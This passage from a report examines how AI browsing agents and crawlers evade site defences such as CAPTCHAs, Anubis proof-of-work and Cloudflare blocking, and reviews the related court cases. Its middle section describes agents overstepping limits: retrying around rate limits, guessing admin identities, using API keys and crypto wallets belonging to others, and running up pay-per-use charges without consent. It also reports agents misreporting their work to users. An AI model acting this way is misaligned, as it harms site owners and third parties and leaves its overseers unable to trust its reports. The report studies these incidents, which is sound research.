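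Fayolle and colleagues built ten decoy sites, each based on a page showing a clock. One site had no protection, seven each had one type of defence, and two combined several. The defences included robots.txt, a filter on user-agent strings, CAPTCHAs (tests to tell people from programs), proof-of-work (a calculation the visitor's computer must complete) and Cloudflare's free tools. To succeed, a visitor had to submit a form containing a code that changed with every visit, so a stored copy of the page would not work. Between 28 January and 24 February 2026, the researchers started 1,449 visits using six browsing agents, six older automation tools and, for comparison, manually operated ordinary browsers.

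As expected, all six agents got past robots.txt and the name filter. All six also completed the proof-of-work.

Two agents passed every defence in at least one setup. OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on the user's computer, did so with both models the researchers tried. Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser extension, did so with Sonnet 4.5. With Opus 4.5, it found the button on one CAPTCHA but failed to click it. Claude for Chrome also refused 20 times to solve that CAPTCHA. The researchers counted refusals as blocks, so a block in the results does not always mean that the agent was unable to pass.

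The combination of open-source defences was the most effective, but three of the six agents still got through it in at least one setup. Five got through the combination that relied on Cloudflare. The sixth, ChatGPT Agent, which signs its requests to identify itself, stalled at one of Cloudflare's checks, probably because of its unusual headers.

These results depend partly on where the visits came from. Even cURL, a simple download program that identifies itself by name, got past Cloudflare's bot controls. Fayolle and colleagues think this was because they ran it from university IP addresses with good reputations. An agent on a user's own computer gets a similar advantage from the user's home IP address.

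Some cloud services provide that advantage to their customers. Skyvern's 206 visits came from 34 networks, about six per network, and the standard cloud version of another agent, Browser Use, connected from 35. Both companies advertise residential proxies, which would explain the spread. Such a service spreads requests over many addresses even if the customer has never heard of per-client limits. ChatGPT Agent, by contrast, always connected from a single network.

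Skyvern was the only tool in the experiment that used Microsoft's Edge browser, and it reported 32 processor cores. A site could have used that combination to link and count Skyvern's visits across all 34 networks. But every Skyvern customer might share those traits, in which case the site could slow down or refuse the whole service but couldn't tell which customer had used up an allowance or owed a fee.

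Fayolle and colleagues trained a classifier on 80% of the recorded visits and tested it on the rest to measure how well different traits identify visitors. They left out the simplest download programs, which do not run scripts.

| Traits used | Visits identified correctly |
|---|---|
| Encrypted connection | 45% |
| IP address and network | 60% |
| Connection, address and network | 81% |
| Browser | 93% |
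| All of these | 99% |

The classifier did poorly with connection traits alone because an agent running in the user's Chrome opens connections the same way the user does. With all the traits together, it could tell every agent from the others and from people, but the human data consisted of 40 visits that the researchers made from their own two Linux laptops. The experiment shows that the agents left recognisable traces, but it is little evidence of how often a site would mistake one of its readers for an agent.

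Stealth modes, which are supposed to hide signs of automation, often made an agent easier to spot. Crawl4AI's stealth mode returned a non-standard value for notification permissions and falsely indicated that the agent had followed links from other websites. Browser Use's stealth mode failed two checks that the ordinary version had passed, probably because it connected from data centres instead of homes.

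### How agents type, scroll and click

*FP-Agent* also examined behavioural traits. Researchers at the University of California, Davis, built a website where visitors could book a flight, shop or post in a forum. They ran seven agents 1,000 times each and asked 56 undergraduates to do the same tasks on their own computers. The agents included ChatGPT Agent, Claude for Chrome and the agent in Comet, the Perplexity browser that is the subject of Amazon's lawsuit.

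Every agent's mouse pointer jumped straight to whatever the agent was about to click, unlike a person's. Three agents pasted text instead of typing it, and ChatGPT Agent used the Windows shortcut for pasting even when its browser reported that it was running on a Mac. Others typed keys less than a hundredth of a second apart on average. Skyvern entered most of a long text at once and typed only the last 20 characters one by one, which the researchers confirmed in its source code.

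A classifier trained on these behaviours identified the seven agents with an F1 score of 0.999. The F1 score reflects both missed and mistaken identifications and has a maximum of 1. The score was 0.82 with browser traits alone, because three of the agents sometimes had identical browser fingerprints. Fayolle and colleagues got better results from browser traits, but they tested a different set of agents and ran the local ones on only two computers.

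Cloudflare's free controls against AI bots stopped only one of the seven agents, Manus. Cloudflare lists Manus as a verified bot, so it probably recognised Manus because the agent identifies itself. The comparison is somewhat unfair to Cloudflare because the researchers had trained their classifier on the same seven agents doing the same three tasks, and they did not test Cloudflare's paid products.

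When the researchers trained the classifier on two tasks and tested it on the third, its score using behaviour alone fell to between 0.63 and 0.80. Adding browser traits brought the score back above 0.93. Even with both kinds of trait, the classifier needed about a minute of activity to reach its best accuracy. That may be soon enough to stop a purchase, but not to stop an agent from reading an article.

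### From the laboratory to real websites

Many websites look for signs of automation without acting on them. Gundelach, Mühlhauser and Herrmann (2026), in *Detecting Bot Detection*, visited 10,000 popular sites with four automated browser setups. Of the sites that loaded, 46% ran scripts that looked for traces of automation software. But only about 7% of the 10,000 sites returned a refusal or an overload message to each of three setups, and 15% returned one to the fourth, largely because its headers identified it as running without a visible window.

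Browsing agents had even less trouble in a study of 2,000 popular sites. *Beyond the Landing Page* (Sakib, Akram et al., 2026) compared two agents with conventional crawlers and 26 human participants. On the opening pages that agents and people both visited, sites refused 3.5% of the agents' visits and 3.0% of the people's. On deeper pages, they refused none of the agents' visits and at most 0.4% of the people's. The study counted only 403 and 429 responses as refusals, so it missed sites that showed a CAPTCHA or altered the page. The agents were also told to visit only ten pages per site, and many operators may have had no reason to object to so few visits.

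The sites were stricter with one conventional crawler, refusing 0.2% of its visits to opening pages but 10.4% of its visits to later ones. Changing the software that controlled the browser removed most of that increase, while simulating mouse movements made almost no difference. This suggests that the sites were reacting to traces of a particular automation tool and making little use of mouse behaviour, the signal that had worked so well in *FP-Agent*.

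Operators have good reason to be cautious, because even a small error rate affects many people on a busy site. On a site with 100,000 human visitors and 1,000 agents a day, a detector that wrongly flags one person in 100 would turn away 1,000 people a day, as many people as there are agents. Yet if tested on 56 people, the same detector would have a 57% chance of making no mistakes. The students in *FP-Agent* were also a narrow group. People who use screen readers or password managers may fill in forms in ways that look automated.

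Fingerprints also go out of date. Several of the tools that Fayolle and colleagues tested changed noticeably within four months, and ChatGPT Agent's browser fingerprint changed during the *FP-Agent* experiment. Neither team's results show how well detection works against an operator determined to avoid it. *Are Web Agents Still Detectable?* (Nilforushan, Sugiura and colleagues, 2026) reports that an agent built to avoid detection got past most of the deployed defences tested.

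### What agents do when they meet a limit

An agent may look for a way around a limit even if its user never asked it to. In *Agent Meltdowns*, Jha, Triedman and colleagues (2026) gave agents ordinary tasks and simulated errors while they worked. In one test, the user wanted a file from a website, and the server returned status code 429. The researchers ran four agent systems, all using OpenAI's GPT-5, 18 times each and recorded behaviour they rated as medium or high severity.

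| Agent system | Runs with attempts to get around the restriction | Runs with false or unsupported claims to the user |
|---|---|---|
| HAL Generalist Agent | 17 | 2 |
| Magentic-One | 14 | 0 |
| Claw Code | 11 | 0 |
| OpenAI Codex | 2 | 14 |

In total, the agents tried to get around the restriction in 44 of the 72 runs (61%). That count includes repeated retries as well as the use of mirrors (copies of a site hosted elsewhere) and proxies, so some agents may only have repeated their requests. A language model did the final sorting, using categories that the researchers had reviewed, and may have misjudged some runs. Still, the difference between 2 and 17 runs with the same underlying model suggests that the software around the model matters a great deal. Codex rarely looked for another route, but it often misreported what it had done or found.

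An agent that gets around a rate limit by retrying repeatedly adds to the load the limit was meant to reduce. Reading an archived copy instead puts no load on the site, but the site cannot count the visit or charge for it.

Agents are still an expensive way to copy pages in bulk. The average cost of a run in this experiment ranged from 18 cents to $2.38, depending on the model, while the bandwidth to fetch a thousand simple pages through home connections costs about 30 cents. Fayolle and colleagues expect the cost of agents to fall.

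Some of the agents in Fayolle and colleagues' experiment also tried odd workarounds when a defence stopped them. Skyvern tried to create an account with the CAPTCHA's maker, using invented details. ChatGPT Agent went to neighbouring decoy sites and clicked buttons there, as if it could get credentials from a less protected site. These agents had instructions to get past the defences, so they weren't acting entirely on their own initiative.

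Agents also try other identities when a system refuses them permission. *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (2026) describes a test in which an agent's account lacked permission to delete a log. In 127 of 288 trials, the agent tried again under a name it had guessed, such as "admin", and the database refused every time. The test involved permissions rather than a request limit, but the agent acted much like a crawler that changes its name after a refusal.

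Most documented cases outside experiments involve permissions, passwords or fees, and few involve a cap on requests. Jha and colleagues note that the system card for Anthropic's Mythos model (the developer's report on its tests) describes harmful behaviour that Anthropic loosely characterises as attempts to finish users' tasks by unwanted means. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) concerns agents that got around the controls isolating them. One heading under "Understanding the incident", "Difficult tasks without a safe exit", could also describe an agent that has run out of requests before finishing its task.

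OpenAI has since notified dozens of outside organisations about agents that bypassed security controls or had other unwanted effects on their systems. Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI* reports that the company's examples include agents that got past subscriptions and other access restrictions. That description is too general to show whether any of them had reached a quota.

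An agent can also avoid a restricted page by using what others have written about it. Futurism reports that the Tow Center, a journalism research centre, tested a browsing agent that would not open *New York Times* articles. The agent pieced together the newspaper's reporting from other outlets' coverage, without breaking through any of the newspaper's controls.

Fortune (2026) reports another case, in which a researcher, Kenneth DeGraff, found OpenAI agents searching the web for exposed API keys, the passcodes that identify a program's account with an online service. The agents used other people's keys to download public crime statistics from an FBI website. The researchers stressed that the agents had circumvented anti-bot restrictions and had not hacked a private database. If the site counted requests by key, it would have attributed the agents' downloads to the keys' owners.

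The case closest to avoiding a metered charge happened on a test network for the cryptocurrency Ethereum, where the tokens have no monetary value. Digital Trends' *OpenAI’s agent ran out of crypto while completing a task* describes an OpenAI research model that had to deploy software there in June 2026 but had no tokens to pay the fees. After failing to get free ones, it searched for wallets it could open with publicly known recovery phrases. It checked 362 addresses, paid the fee from somebody else's wallet without the owner's consent, and left this out of its report.

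In *My codex session hit its subscription limit*, a user of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, describes a similar problem that cost real money. When one of ten sessions reached its usage limit, the agent wrote programs that sent the remaining work to OpenAI's pay-per-use service, using a key it found in the project's files. The user says these programs made 1,917 requests in a day and cost about $453. This is one customer's account, though the customer cites the billing records. The pay-per-use service metered every request, but the agent had switched to it without asking the person who would be billed.

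## Proof-of-work, decoy pages and default blocking in use

A site that can't tell crawlers from readers can make every visitor do a little computing before receiving a page, as the free program Anubis does. Хакер's *Опенсорсный инструмент Anubis блокирует ИИ-скраперов* (2025) reports that the developer Xe Iaso wrote Anubis in January 2025 after an Amazon crawler followed practically every link on Iaso's code server, which restarted about 500 times in two days. By July people had downloaded it nearly 200,000 times, and its users included UNESCO and the Linux desktop project GNOME, according to 404 Media's *The Open-Source Software Saving the Internet From AI Bot Scrapers*.

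### How Anubis works

Anubis sits between the visitor and the website. It sends the visitor's browser a string of characters and a script. The script adds a number to the string and computes the result's SHA-256 hash, a fixed-length code that nobody can predict without doing the calculation. It tries one number after another until it finds a hash that begins with enough zeros. Iaso explains in *docs/design* that the server needs only one calculation to check the answer. The browser then gets a pass that lets it read the site without solving more puzzles.

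Each digit of the hash has 16 possible values, so on average one hash in 16 begins with a zero. Finding one that begins with *d* zeros takes 16^*d* attempts on average, which is 65,536 for the usual setting of four zeros and just over a million for five. The puzzle depends partly on the visitor's IP address, so a crawler that keeps changing its address has to keep solving new puzzles. Help Net Security's *Anubis* (2025) describes the protection as economic, because a single reader barely notices the computation but it is supposed to add up for somebody copying a whole site.

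### What a thousand pages cost

The crawler's cost of solving puzzles adds up very slowly. In *Anubis*, Ormandy measured about 2.1 million hashes a second on the small virtual machine that Google offers for free. In a forum discussion with hedora, the commenter jsnell equated two cents' worth of computing with two hours on a server processor, which implies a price of one cent an hour. The table uses this hash rate and price, and assumes the worst case for the crawler, in which it uses a new address and solves a new puzzle for every page.

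| Zeros required | Processor time for 1,000 pages | Cost of 1,000 pages | Reader's average wait, desktop browser | Reader's average wait, slow phone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 31 seconds | 0.009 cents | 0.13 seconds | 55 seconds |
| 5 | 8 minutes | 0.14 cents | 2 seconds | 15 minutes |
| 6 | 2 hours 13 minutes | 2.2 cents | 34 seconds | 3 hours 53 minutes |

The desktop column uses half a million hashes a second, the speed that *Who does Anubis actually stop?* (Zakaria, 2026) assumes for a script in a browser. Zakaria put the delay that a reader notices at one to five seconds for four zeros, including page loading. The phone column uses 1,200 hashes a second, which one visitor reported from a test page that Ryabitsev set up for kernel.org. That phone then slowed down further and never finished. It was probably an unusually bad case, though Fudzilla also mentions phone users waiting up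 to two minutes at GNOME. By chance, about one visitor in 20 needs more than three times the average number of attempts.

Even with six zeros, the puzzles would add 2.2 cents to the roughly 30 cents that a thousand simple pages cost in home-connection bandwidth. To add a dollar per thousand pages, about what a scraping vendor charges, a site would need puzzles that take six minutes per page on a server processor, or about half an hour on a phone if phones are five times slower, as jsnell assumed. Such long waits make proof-of-work a poor substitute for a per-request charge. Puzzles also burden readers with old phones the most, whereas a site could charge companies a high fee and readers nothing.

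### The critics and the maintainers

Ormandy calculated that the free machine could earn week-long passes to 11,508 sites, one for each of the project's GitHub followers, in about six minutes. After Symbiote counted half a million addresses scraping one site, someone objected in a reply that such a crawler needs half a million passes for that site alone. The objection is correct, but at Ormandy's speed those passes would take a little over four hours and cost about four cents.

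The post *anubis works* makes a better case for the design. A crawler can avoid most of the puzzles by keeping one address or by giving its own name, but the site can then slow it down by ordinary means. Something similar happened in August 2026 on the code server of the Haskell programming language. Anubis sets puzzles for visitors whose user-agent string contains "Mozilla", as almost every browser's does, and blocks known bots by name from a list. A crawler calling itself Lightpanda got through from 1.4 million addresses because the name had a capital P in the list. Magnus Viernickel, who helps run the server, found that the name also made the crawler easy to ban.

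Iaso relied on more than the computation the puzzle requires. *Block AI scrapers with Anubis* argues that most scrapers can't run the script at all, and that any scraper that solves the puzzle is "functionally a browser" and may as well be let in. The design note calls the puzzle a placeholder, meant to allow time to develop better ways of recognising automated browsers.

In March 2025, only about 3.2% of requests to GNOME's code server got past Anubis, Slashdot reported. The crawlers probably couldn't run Anubis's script, since saving a hundredth of a cent per thousand pages wouldn't be enough reason for an operator to give up a site. In a laboratory test by Fayolle and colleagues, Anubis also stopped simple download programs, which fits this explanation, though the researchers think the programs' undisguised names also contributed.

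A proof-of-work defence such as Anubis works only until somebody writes a solver. In July 2026, Zakaria asked an AI coding assistant to read a discussion on kernel.org, and when Anubis blocked it, the assistant wrote a program that solved the puzzle. Corbet had expected such workarounds and never installed Anubis at LWN. He reasoned in *ai bot traffic*, a thread with brennen, that scraper operators would add code to solve the puzzle as soon as Anubis got in their way, and that they had little reason to care about using processor time on other people's machines.

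### From SourceHut to kernel.org

SourceHut installed Anubis on its code-browsing pages in March 2025, after a week of disruption. SourceHut (2025) told its users that logged-in users skipped the puzzle and that it did not affect programs that fetched code through the proper channels. A month later, DeVault (2025) wrote in *You cannot have our user's data* that the company was already looking at an alternative called go-away, which doesn't necessarily need JavaScript. SourceHut had switched to go-away by August, according to Andy (2025) in *Anubis for Debian Server?*.

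Hess (2025), in *Future of git.openwrt.org*, reported "so far, so good" after Anubis had run on OpenWrt's wiki for a day. But in August 2025 Codeberg, a code-hosting community in Berlin, slowed down badly under crawlers that had learned to solve Anubis's puzzles. Some of the crawlers came from networks run by the Chinese company Huawei, according to Briefly's *Codeberg beset by AI bots that now bypass Anubis defense*.

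The longest record comes from kernel.org, which began in the spring of 2025 with a puzzle that required a hash with four leading zeros. Most crawlers disappeared, then began solving the puzzle, and continued to solve it after the administrators made it harder, according to HCC's *AI-crawlers belasten Linux-infrastructuur*. By August 2025 Ryabitsev had evidence that they were solving puzzles that required five zeros. He wrote that requiring six would leave the site usable only for "extremely patient people".

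Anubis still stops many requests at kernel.org. Borisov, in *Kernel.org Battles AI Crawlers Generating Millions of Daily Requests*, puts the share at about two thirds. In another post, Ryabitsev put it at about 45%, including some filtering of odd-looking requests. Neither figure shows how many pages the crawlers failed to get. If a crawler retries each page from a new address and succeeds on the third attempt, Anubis stops two thirds of its requests, but the crawler still gets every page.

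The exchange also requires more computing from kernel.org than from the crawlers. It's FOSS's *AI Crawlers Are Bleeding The Linux Kernel Repo's Compute Power* reports that displaying all 1.48 million changes to the Linux code as web pages takes 280 hours of processor time, or 0.68 seconds a page. A pass at five zeros takes half a second on Ormandy's slow machine. A crawler that uses the pass for four pages before changing address computes for an eighth of a second per page, less than a fifth of the server's time. Copying the whole code history in the intended way would take the server only 200 seconds.

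Ryabitsev now hopes to reduce the load on the server and is looking at ways to store old changes as finished pages on disk, so that it no longer has to produce them on demand. Borisov says kernel.org may also cut the number of URLs that crawlers can visit and limit the most demanding functions for anonymous users.

### Mazes of worthless pages

Some site owners try to distract crawlers instead. In *Scrapers and ideas for how to deal with them*, a discussion on the Fedora Linux project's forum, one participant describes the usual design. The site contains a link that people can't see. A crawler that follows every link reaches a page of generated nonsense whose links all lead to more nonsense.

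Хакер reports that Nepenthes builds a maze of decoy pages, and that its author describes it as deliberately malicious software in which a crawler may wander for months. Cloudflare's version, AI Labyrinth, serves AI-generated text. Another program, Iocaine, is by algernon, the administrator whose maze seemed to drive disguised crawlers away.

Besides keeping crawlers busy, decoy text might spoil the models that AI companies train on it. Iaso considers this wishful thinking and told an interviewer that it "ends up using more compute than you end up saving", The Decoder reports. heise online's *Like peeing in the sea* notes that Iaso provides a different defence and so has an interest in the matter.

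Whether Iaso's point about computing holds depends on what the decoy replaces. The private server that received five million requests in a day in April 2026 had a single virtual processor and used Iocaine to shield its real services. At a steady 50 requests a second, generating and sending decoys was enough to saturate the processor, which implies about 20 milliseconds of processor time per request. On kernel.org, where a real page takes 680 milliseconds, a decoy that took 20 would save most of that time. A site that serves static pages would probably use more processor time on the decoy than on the real page.

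Decoy pages give a crawler little reason to leave. The server returns them as successful responses, so a scraping vendor that bills per successful request might even be paid for them, unless its customer checks the text. The owner of the private server found that the crawlers kept returning to request more pages.

Site owners can at least use decoys to identify bots. The same owner blocked every group of 256 neighbouring IP addresses if a visitor from any of them had opened a decoy page in the past hour. On the worst day, loading the list of blocked addresses took fifteen minutes. Four days later, visits to decoy pages rose sharply while the share of requests that Iocaine recognised as automated fell, so some crawlers had probably become better at passing as human readers.

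A site also needs a way to choose which visitors get the decoys. When a reader asked why kernel.org didn't feed its scrapers garbage, Ryabitsev replied that he could identify them only afterwards, from the combination of pages each address had requested. Each address makes three to five requests and never returns, so he can't serve it decoys once he has identified it.

### Refusing every bot that isn't on a list

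Under a default block, a site refuses all automated visitors except those on an approved list, so the owner no longer has to name each crawler to exclude. Cloudflare brought this approach to a mass market in July 2025 by announcing that it would block AI scrapers by default, even for customers on its free plan.

A year later, Cloudflare announced stricter treatment for crawlers that collect pages for both search and AI. Digiday's *Declared ‘good bots,’ mixed-use crawlers, gray scrapers* reports that from 15 September 2026, the defaults would admit search crawlers but block AI training and agents on pages with advertisements. As of July, Cloudflare had not resolved the hardest case, Google's crawler, which serves both purposes and which sites may be unable to block without disappearing from Google's search results. Cloudflare's chief strategy officer, Stephanie Cohen, said the company wanted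 to find a solution before the deadline.

About a fifth of the web runs through Cloudflare, so its default settings affect many sites even if few owners look at them. Chris Dicker, who runs the publisher Candr Media, expects owners' inertia to reduce the supply of free pages and raise the cost of crawling. But he points out that scrapers can use home connections or buy the pages from a broker.

Some large publishers have also adopted default blocking. *More News Sites Default To Blocking AI Crawlers* (Southern, 2026) reports that Reuters and Time now admit only approved crawlers. People Inc. switched in January 2026, after crawlers it had blocked by name kept returning in new disguises and eventually through people's home internet connections. Its innovation chief, Jon Roberts, told Digiday's conference that a list of blocked names is useless. People Inc. now admits 38 bots a day and blocks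 tens of millions of requests from AI crawlers.

Those numbers show that the block stops many requests, but they don't measure how many get through. A default block applies only to visitors the site recognises as automated, and crawlers that use home connections are the hardest to recognise. A count of blocked requests can't include the crawlers that People Inc. mistook for readers. Phil Andraos of Reuters admits that his company's block is not "100% foolproof". Jahn, whose company sells bot detection, estimates that disguised crawlers make up about a quarter of all traffic at major news brands, about the same share as crawlers that identify themselves.

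Blocking still has commercial value even if some scrapers get through. Roberts treats it as the first step towards selling access, since nobody pays for what is free. Jahn wants publishers to go further and test every visitor, including human readers, on the first page. The aim is to make scraping unreliable and expensive enough to push the middlemen into licensing talks.

### Costs to readers, archives and small sites

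Anubis prompts visitors to turn on JavaScript and disable some privacy add-ons. Zakaria's claim that this shuts out text browsers, feed readers and screen readers is too sweeping. Screen readers usually work with ordinary browsers, and one kernel.org visitor found in 2025 that the text browser Lynx could open the site without solving a puzzle. But a few months later the same site locked out Ormandy, who also wasn't using a desktop browser. Zakaria also estimates that waiting two seconds for each of ten million puzzles a day would waste 230 years of people's time every year. The two seconds are plausible, but the ten million is only an illustration.

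Cruder defences shut people out completely. In *Can't reach dev.gnupg.org* (2026), a contributor to the encryption project GnuPG asks why one of its sites has been down for maintenance for weeks. The administrators had blocked large ranges of addresses on networks they associated with AI scrapers, and the site was down only for those networks. According to stephan and drh (2025), the database project SQLite required visitors to log in to see most of its source-code pages, though they could log in as "anonymous".

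Rules against automated copying harm archives, which depend on it. *Anubis*, the project page from Iaso's company Techaro, calls the program "a bit of a nuclear response" and warns that it may block the Internet Archive, a non-profit library that preserves copies of web pages. Site owners can exempt the Archive, but *340 Local News Outlets Now Blocking The Internet Archive* (Bode, 2026) reports that more than 340 American local news sites now limit its access, partly because publishers fear that AI companies will take their articles from the Archive's copies.

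That fear is reasonable, since a block on a newspaper's own site doesn't protect copies elsewhere. But blocking the Archive means some local reporting may vanish when its publisher closes or deletes it. B.J. Mendelson, who edits a newsletter in an area of New York State with little local news, relies on the Archive for articles from defunct papers. The Archive has responded by restricting bulk downloads and working with Cloudflare to watch for bots. It is also helping to train newsrooms to preserve their own work.

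Defenders of these measures answer that the alternative is often no site at all. Anubis's standard notice, Techaro's *Making sure you're not a bot!*, tells visitors that scraping causes outages that make a site unavailable to everyone, and that a version without JavaScript is in progress. DeVault rejects the advice that SourceHut should buy faster machines or negotiate with AI companies, because he doesn't accept that those companies are entitled to the data. Ryabitsev told kernel.org's users that he hated the puzzles as much as they did, but that the other options, including dependence on a particular vendor, were worse.

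That dependence worries other small operators too. Techaro recommends Cloudflare for most sites. But when volunteers at OSGeo, a foundation for open mapping software, considered it, lnicola objected in *tracsvn and gitea under ai bot attacks* that Cloudflare would be able to read all their traffic, including passwords. Haskell's developers had the same argument in August 2026 after the Lightpanda attack. Simon Peyton Jones suggested a fast server for logged-in users and a separate, possibly slow one for everyone else. Another developer replied that running their own server had been a failure, and that they should leave it to a hosting company with more staff and better equipment.

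## Court cases and proposed laws on disguised crawlers

Site owners who can't block disguised crawlers technically have begun to sue the companies they suspect, and publishers are lobbying for laws that would require crawlers to identify themselves. A lawsuit can produce better evidence than a server log, because a court can order a company to hand over internal documents and answer questions under oath. The main rulings so far came before this evidence-gathering stage.

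A complaint gives only one side's account. In its suit against Perplexity and three scraping companies, Reddit made every allegation except those about its own actions "upon information and belief", which means it believes them but doesn't know them first-hand. If a defendant asks for a dismissal, the judge assumes that the alleged facts are true and decides only whether they would break the law. So when most of Reddit's claims survived in July 2026, the judge had not found that anyone scraped anything, as Search Engine World's *Reddit’s DMCA Case Against Scrapers Survives, Despite Google’s Earlier Loss* points out. A request for a preliminary injunction, an order that applies until the trial, is a better test of the allegations because the judge weighs sworn statements from both sides. Amazon's suit against Perplexity has produced rulings of that kind.

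### Is robots.txt or a rate limit a "technological measure"?

Reddit and Google each sued under section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), a 1998 US law. The section forbids circumventing a "technological measure" that effectively controls access to a copyrighted work, and selling tools for doing so. A measure effectively controls access if, in its ordinary operation, people must supply some information or complete some process, with the copyright owner's authority, to reach the work, as they clearly must with a password.

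Crawling a site in violation of its robots.txt file doesn't break the anti-circumvention rules, according to Judge Stein's December 2025 ruling in the publisher Ziff Davis's suit against OpenAI. Barry Sookman's *Ziff Davis v OpenAI* reports that this was the first such ruling in an AI copyright case. The ruling fits the definition of an access control, because the server sends the page to a crawler that ignores robots.txt without requiring it to supply information or complete a process.

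A rate limit is a harder case, and none of the rulings described here settles it. The server refuses requests above the limit, so the limit is more than a notice. But anyone can read the first pages without a password or a test, and a crawler with a new IP address gets the next page by requesting it as any reader would. A defendant could argue that the limit controls how fast someone can read the work rather than whether they can access it. A test that comes before the page, such as a CAPTCHA or Anubis's puzzle, fits the definition better.

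### Two suits over Google's SearchGuard

Google launched SearchGuard in January 2025 to keep automated programs from collecting its search results. Internet Cases explains that the system uses JavaScript challenges and CAPTCHAs. In December 2025 Google sued SerpApi, which sells search results as data, and accused it of circumventing SearchGuard and selling a service for doing so. Google estimated that SerpApi sent it hundreds of millions of artificial searches a day, according to MediaPost's *Data Scraper Urges Judge To Throw Out Google Lawsuit*. SerpApi replied that Google had built its own search engine with "swarms of bots", and that neither company circumvents anything when it scrapes.

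PPC Land's *Google loses DMCA bid to treat search scraping like DVD piracy* reports that Judge Gonzalez Rogers dismissed both of Google's claims on 20 July 2026. Google can't bring the claims again over search results that contain no copyrighted content. It could refile over results with copyrighted parts, such as licensed images, but only if it could allege that the images' owners had authorised SearchGuard to protect them. Search Engine Journal reports that Google had 21 days to refile and that the judge paused the exchange of evidence in the meantime. The judge based the ruling on whose content SearchGuard protected, so she didn't test Google's figure for SerpApi's traffic.

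Reddit's suit, filed in October 2025, concerns the same barrier. According to Bloomberg Government's *Reddit Sues Perplexity, Others Over Alleged Data Scraping* (2025), Reddit accuses SerpApi, Oxylabs and AWMProxy of collecting Reddit posts from Google's results for resale, and Perplexity of buying from at least one of them. Reddit's decoy post is part of its evidence. According to Loeb & Loeb's *Reddit v. SerpApi LLC* (2026), Reddit also alleges that SerpApi's tool gets past SearchGuard with proxies, fake user-agent strings and a "ludicrous speed" feature.

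Perplexity argued that the law does not make a company liable for merely buying scraped data. Bloomberg Law's *Perplexity Blasts Reddit’s ‘Daisy Chain’ Site-Scraping Claims* (2026) reports that the company called the steps between itself and the alleged wrongdoing a "daisy chain".

On 31 July Judge Paul Engelmayer let most of Reddit's case against SerpApi and Perplexity go ahead. Reddit's users generally keep the copyright in their posts, so Reddit was trying to protect other people's work, as Google was in a separate case. Engelmayer distinguished the two cases by their licences. Reddit's deal with Google names specific prohibited uses, whereas Google had only asserted in general terms that it held licences, according to Shopifreaks' *Reddit’s DMCA case against SerpApi and Perplexity survives dismissal* (2026).

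His reasoning about Perplexity matters to every company that obtains pages through a vendor. He read one part of section 1201 as covering companies that make circumvention tools and another as covering companies that use them. Perplexity could be a user, because Reddit alleges that Perplexity set the parameters and conducted "the actual queries itself". A company that orders finished pages without running queries has a better defence. Reddit may need Perplexity's contracts and technical records to show whether Perplexity ran the queries or only ordered the pages.

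The judge also left open whether circumvention is illegal only when it is linked to copyright infringement. Appeals courts disagree on this, but he held that Reddit's allegations would meet the stricter test. A newspaper that owns its articles and protects them with its own challenge should have an easier case than Reddit or Google, since it wouldn't have to explain why it can sue over someone else's work or barrier.

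### Amazon against Perplexity's Comet browser

Amazon relied on a different law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), which punishes people who access a computer without authorisation. A company can sue under it after losing at least $5,000 in a year.

Perplexity's browser, Comet, runs on the user's computer and includes an AI agent, the Assistant, that can shop in the user's Amazon account. Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity's chief executive that Perplexity's AI products were not allowed to use its store, and it repeated this afterwards. Perplexity chose not to send a user-agent string that would have shown when the Assistant was active and let Amazon block it. Amazon sued in November 2025. Perplexity called the suit an attempt to suppress a competing product that undermines Amazon's advertising, according to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform*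 (2026).

Judge Maxine Chesney granted an injunction on 9 March 2026. She relied on a 2016 decision against Power Ventures, a company that had caused messages to go out through its users' Facebook accounts after Facebook told it to stop. Under that reasoning, a customer's permission isn't enough to allow access once the site has refused it.

The Ninth Circuit appeals court vacated the injunction on 4 August. Smith (2026), in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc*, reasoned that the CFAA applies only to someone who "accesses" a computer, which means entering it. According to his account, drawn partly from EFF's *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026), the Assistant takes screenshots on the user's machine, sends them to Perplexity and receives instructions back. Only the user's browser contacts Amazon. Smith concluded that the user accesses Amazon, using the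 Assistant as a tool. He added that courts must read an ambiguous criminal law in the defendant's favour, and that Amazon's reading could have exposed ordinary shoppers to prosecution.

The court did not decide whether a user's permission outweighs a site's refusal, because that question would have arisen only if Perplexity itself had accessed Amazon's computers. Smith confined the decision to the facts in the record, left other legal claims open and noted that Amazon can still set terms of service for its own users. The reasoning would help a browsing agent that runs in the cloud much less, because the provider's own computers load the site's pages.

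The record in this case is unusually informative about how an agent works because the two companies largely agree on the facts of its operation. Chesney also found "essentially undisputed" evidence that Amazon had spent well over $5,000 on its response, including many hours of staff time building tools to block Comet. But the companies dispute whether Perplexity knowingly changed the Assistant's user-agent string after Amazon first blocked it, and Smith did not resolve the point. A knowing change would have been the most direct evidence of evasion.

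Smith found Amazon's evidence of harm weak. The company's sworn declarations said the Assistant might not choose the best price or delivery method. Only one of its expert's security examples involved a shopping site, and that site wasn't Amazon. The case returned to Chesney's court. Amazon said it disagreed with the ruling and was evaluating its next steps, according to Engadget's *Perplexity has successfully overturned Amazon's injunction on its AI shopping bot*.

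### Public pages and broken contracts

Most of the crawlers that site operators complain about request pages that anyone can open, not password-protected accounts like Amazon's. In hiQ Labs v. LinkedIn (2022), the Ninth Circuit concluded that scraping public profiles probably isn't access "without authorization", even though LinkedIn had told hiQ to stop and had tried to block it. Under that decision, a crawler that changes its IP address after a 403 on a public site is unlikely to be hacking. LinkedIn later won on a different ground, that hiQ had broken its user agreement.

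Reddit sued Anthropic under contract law in a California state court in June 2025, alleging that Anthropic's bots had visited Reddit more than 100,000 times after Anthropic said it had blocked them from doing so. Anthropic disputes the claims. Reddit's logs could be strong evidence if the requests came from Anthropic's own IP addresses, but a crawler's name alone would prove little because other programs often forge it.

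Chris Dicker's company, Candr Media, has put a price on AI access in its terms. *Publishers versus bots* (Ponsford, 2026) reports that a notice on its site Trusted Reviews says AI access carries a "contractual payment obligation", and that Dicker could invoice scrapers £500 an article and pursue the debt in the small-claims court. This avoids arguments about copyright and access, but Dicker would still have to show that a scraper had agreed to the terms, and he can invoice only scrapers he can identify.

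### Three bills to make bots identify themselves

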